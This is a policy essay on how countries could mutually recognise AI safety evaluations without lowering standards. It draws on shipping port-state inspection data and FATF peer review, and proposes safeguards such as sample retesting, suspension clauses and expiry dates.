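Without recognition, each country treats the two models alike, but the countries disagree. With recognition, they agree about each model, but both release one and refuse the other, which is just as dangerous. The rule is the same throughout, and the testing is as uneven as before. Recognition leaves people in B worse off, because their own laboratory would have caught the model from A, and people in A better off, because A would otherwise have released both models.

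### Choosing the easiest authority

The developer in B now has a good reason to take its next model to the laboratory in A. Recognition lowers standards in this way if four things are true:

- some authorities or laboratories are more lenient than others;
- developers can choose between them;
- an approval from one is valid everywhere;
- the lenient ones gain from attracting applicants, for example through fees or investment.

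If countries recognize each other's evaluations, a developer that goes to a lenient country gains access to all of their markets instead of only that country's. Choosing a lenient laboratory is also much easier than moving a company, since the developer only has to give the laboratory access to the model.

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers may move to countries with fewer restrictions if they find safety audits too burdensome, but it gives no example of a developer that has done so. One of its proposed remedies is mutual recognition of core safety standards. This could make the problem worse if countries agreed on the standards but not on how to check compliance, because more countries would then accept certificates from careless authorities.

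### How shipping deals with lenient registries

Shipping, one of the models for the international organisation that Trager and colleagues propose, has met all four conditions for decades. Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country, which registers the ship and certifies that it meets common international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions. Owners can often choose the flag of a country they have no other connection to, and registries compete for their business on fees, taxes and service as well as strictness. Many flag states leave the ship surveys to private companies.

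Other countries normally accept the certificates, but their port officials can board a foreign ship and detain it if they find serious faults. In most of Europe and in Canada, officials coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), officials carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained a ship in 688 of them. The table shows the results for seven flags and their places on the performance lists that took effect in July 2026.

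| Flag | Inspections, 2025 | Detentions, 2025 | Detention rate | Performance list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 35 | 12 | 34.3% | Black |
| Tanzania | 85 | 24 | 28.2% | Black |
| Comoros | 89 | 21 | 23.6% | Black |
| Panama | 1,891 | 103 | 5.4% | White |
| Liberia | 2,221 | 105 | 4.7% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 1,657 | 55 | 3.3% | White |
| Norway | 548 | 10 | 1.8% | White |
| All flags | 16,474 | 688 | 4.2% | |

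Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have three of the world's largest registries, which mostly register foreign-owned ships. They account for 35% of the inspections and 38% of the detentions, so their ships are detained only slightly more often than average. Cameroon, Tanzania and Comoros account for 1.3% of the inspections but 8% of the detentions. Competition has therefore not reduced every large registry to the lowest standard, but owners of bad ships can still find a country that will register them.

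Officials choose which ships to inspect partly by risk, so these rates do not describe each flag's whole fleet. Cameroon's rate is also based on only 35 inspections, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 51%, though even 21% is far above Norway's rate.

### Why port inspections affect the registries

Port inspections give registries a commercial reason to be strict. A ship can qualify as low-risk, and so face fewer inspections, only if its flag is on the white list and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization. Inspections and detentions delay ships and cost owners money, so a flag with a good record is more attractive to them. This probably helps explain why the largest registries stay close to the average, although nobody can observe how they would behave without port inspections.

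The incentive is weaker once a flag has reached the white list. The formula for the lists sets 7% as an acceptable detention rate and adds a margin for chance. On the Paris MoU's current lists, Panama had 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, or 5.9%. It could have had about 30 more detentions and stayed on the white list. An AI agreement with a similar pass mark would give weak regulators a reason to improve but do little to improve adequate ones.

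The Paris MoU also keeps records on the private companies that survey ships for flag states. In 2025, officials found serious faults attributable to the surveyor in 0.1% of inspections involving the Norwegian company DNV and 5.1% of those involving the Bulgarian Register of Shipping. The second figure is based on only 4 detentions in 78 inspections. Countries that recognise AI evaluations should likewise keep separate records for laboratories and for the authorities that supervise them, because a country with a good regulator can still have a careless laboratory.

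The Asia-Pacific counterpart, the Tokyo MoU, recorded 35,546 inspections in 2025. World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports that the Tokyo MoU credits inspections with helping to eliminate substandard ships, citing a fall in the casualty rate and its strong correlation with the detention rate. The Tokyo MoU is assessing its own work, however, and newer ships could explain part of the improvement.

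Port inspections miss substandard ships that pass through European coastal waters without calling at a port. Others sail under a "false flag", which Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* describes as flying a country's flag without that country's knowledge or a genuine registration. Country B would have a similar problem with a model that anyone can download. But if a developer sells a model openly in B, B could follow the port inspectors' approach by accepting A's report at first, testing the public version later and suspending access if it finds a serious fault.

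### Reviewing the regulators

A group of countries can also check whether each member's authorities do their job. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), another model for the proposed AI organisation, does this for rules against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Experts from other countries carry out many of its reviews.

FATF reviewers give each country two sets of scores, according to FATF's guide to its method. They rate how well the country's laws and procedures comply with each of 40 recommendations. They also rate how effective the country is on 11 outcomes, such as whether supervision works in practice. Applied to AI, the first set would show whether country A requires laboratories to test whether their models can help with biological weapons, and the second would show whether its authority notices when a laboratory runs the test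 badly.

The FATF review process takes more than a year. Under an early version of the current procedures, reviewers send the country a draft of the areas they plan to examine at least six months before they visit. They agree on these areas with the country where possible, but they make the final choice. The visit usually lasts 13 to 16 working days, and reviewers can meet banks and other companies without officials in the room. The country then comments on a draft report. After the review, it has three years to correct the problems, according to the procedures summary in FATF (2022).

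Countries with serious weaknesses may go on the grey list, a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. Each listed country agrees to an action plan, and reviewers check on site that the reforms have begun before it can leave. Bulgaria, for example, committed to its plan in October 2023. In June 2026, FATF (2026) judged that Bulgaria had substantially completed the plan and needed an on-site check. It left the list on 30 October with Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Haiti has been working on its plan since 2021 and has missed every deadline.

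A separate black list covers Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF calls on other countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply stricter checks to business with Myanmar.

### What the grey list costs a country

FATF does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to countries on the grey list, but many banks become more cautious. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimates that listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. A country recovers only 40% to 70% of the loss when it leaves the list, perhaps because banks find it expensive to rebuild relationships they have ended.

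Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found a much larger fall of 7.6% of GDP in a sample of 89 mostly emerging and developing economies. The two figures measure slightly different things, because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing from changes investors had already made during the review. Several older studies found little or no effect, so the size of the cost remains uncertain.

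Poorer countries have more to lose from being listed. RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* notes that people in listed African countries may lose access to banking, pay higher fees and wait longer for money from relatives abroad. An AI organisation that published a list of weak regulators could cause similar harm if foreign customers avoided all products from a listed country, even safe ones. It could reduce this harm by naming the kind of evaluation that is unreliable instead of listing the whole country.

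### Whether countries improve or learn to pass

Countries' laws have improved greatly following the reviews. In an assessment of its own results, FATF (2022) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but only 10% had effective supervision. Similarly, 52% of countries had adequate laws on revealing who really owns a company, but only 9% were substantially effective in this area. FATF concluded that many countries take a "tick box" approach.

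The procedures may encourage this. Reviewers count any law in force by the end of their visit, so a country with months of notice can pass one just in time, though it can't produce a record of successful investigations as quickly. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Lagarda and Verastegui also caution that their own results show pressure on countries' finances, not a reduction in money laundering.

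Part of the gap between laws and results may reflect a delay, since a new supervisor needs time to hire staff and build cases. FATF has also changed what it measures. *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) criticised the 2003 to 2012 reviews for having objectives too imprecise for reliable evaluation. The next round introduced the 11 outcomes, and the current one gives them more weight and shortens the cycle from about ten years to six.

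Peer review seems good at getting countries to adopt common rules, but the evidence that it makes supervision effective is much weaker. For AI, reviewers could add a test that is hard to prepare for. They could train a harmless ability into a model, hide it, and ask the laboratories in every member country to find it. Because reviewers would know what was hidden, they could measure how often each laboratory missed it. A laboratory might still work harder on a model it suspected was a test, so reviewers should present the model as ordinary work where they can.

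### What repeating a test adds

Even a good laboratory sometimes makes mistakes, and recognition can spread them, as happened when many authorities relied on the US certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. A second or third evaluation can catch a mistake, but it helps less if it tends to fail for the same reasons as the first.

As an illustration, if each evaluation misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time, three independent evaluations all miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if half of each evaluation's misses come from a flaw common to all three, such as an outdated benchmark, all three miss it about 10% of the time. Adding more laboratories with the same flaw would not bring that rate below 10%.

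Extra evaluations also produce more false alarms. If each evaluation wrongly rates a safe model as dangerous 5% of the time, three independent evaluations will produce at least one false alarm about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³).

| Evaluations and rule for refusing release | Danger missed, if misses are independent | Danger missed, if half of misses are shared | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | 20% | 20% | 5% |
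| Two, refuse if either finds danger | 4% | 11% | 10% |
| Three, refuse if any finds danger | 0.8% | 10% | 14% |
| Three, refuse if at least two find danger | 10% | 13% | 0.7% |

When the evaluations share a flaw, the second cuts misses from 20% to 11%, but the third cuts them by only about one more percentage point. If each evaluation costs €2 million, the developer would do better to spend the third €2 million on a different kind of test. Requiring two findings of danger before acting nearly eliminates false alarms but gives up much of the protection. An authority could instead treat a single alarm as a reason to investigate before it decides.

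Harmonising tests can make it less useful for a second laboratory to repeat an evaluation. When two laboratories use different tools and elicitation methods, their results are hard to compare, but they are less likely to overlook the same danger. Countries could therefore agree on a common core of tests, so that they can compare results, and leave each laboratory some time to look for problems in its own way.

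The benefit also depends on authorities sharing what they find. If three countries each run an evaluation but don't exchange results, each country still has a 20% chance of missing the danger.

Developers can benefit from repeated evaluations if they choose which results to submit. Suppose a developer has a dangerous model tested by three independent laboratories and shows the authorities only the most favourable report. The chance that at least one laboratory misses the danger is 49% (1 − 0.8³), compared with 20% for a single evaluation. Recognition makes this easier, because the favourable report would then count in every member country.

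Repeating an evaluation is worthwhile when a mistake could do severe harm and the second evaluator uses different methods, or when the first result is close to the limit or looks doubtful. Rerunning the same automated benchmark with the same settings is mostly a waste. It can reveal a recording error or fraud, but B can usually find these by checking the logs and repeating a few tests.

### Safeguards in a recognition agreement

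Members of an agreement can use five kinds of clause to keep recognition from lowering standards.

A **minimum scope** is what an evaluation must cover before other countries have to accept it. For frontier models, it could list the dangers to test for, the minimum elicitation effort and whether evaluators must test with safeguards switched off. Developers would then gain less by choosing a laboratory that does very little testing. The clause should cover how well the work is done as well as whether a procedure exists, as the money-laundering reviews show.

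**Sample retesting** lets B check a laboratory without repeating every test. Suppose 4 of the 20 results from A are wrong and B would notice the error in any test it repeated. If B repeats 2 tests chosen at random, it has a 37% chance of finding at least one error. With 5 tests the chance is 72%, and with 10 it is 96%. B should choose the tests after it receives A's report, so that the laboratory cannot take extra care with only those tests.

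A duty to give **notice of changes** lets B know when the evidence may no longer apply. The duty should cover errors, changes to the model, and changes in a laboratory's methods or ownership. To stop developers from hiding unfavourable reports, the agreement could require them to register each evaluation before it begins and disclose the result.

A **suspension clause** lets B act before an investigation is complete. Port authorities in the Paris MoU refused access to ships 45 times from 2023 to 2025, 33 of them after repeated detentions. Each ban applies to one ship, so others under the same flag can still enter. B could similarly suspend one model first, then stop accepting a laboratory's reports if it found a pattern of errors in them, and suspend recognition of A as a whole only if A's authority failed to respond. The clause should state what A must do to restore recognition, because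 an open-ended suspension could damage a laboratory long after it had corrected the problem.

**Expiry dates** force members to look at the evidence again. The current Paris MoU flag lists run until 6 July 2027 and use inspection results from the previous three calendar years. Recognition of an AI laboratory could last a year, with shorter periods for individual test results. Members would have less evidence for each renewal than port authorities do, because the Paris MoU lists a flag only after at least 30 inspections in three years, and few AI laboratories will examine that many frontier models in that time. Members would therefore need to rely partly on joint tests and models with known hidden abilities for renewals.
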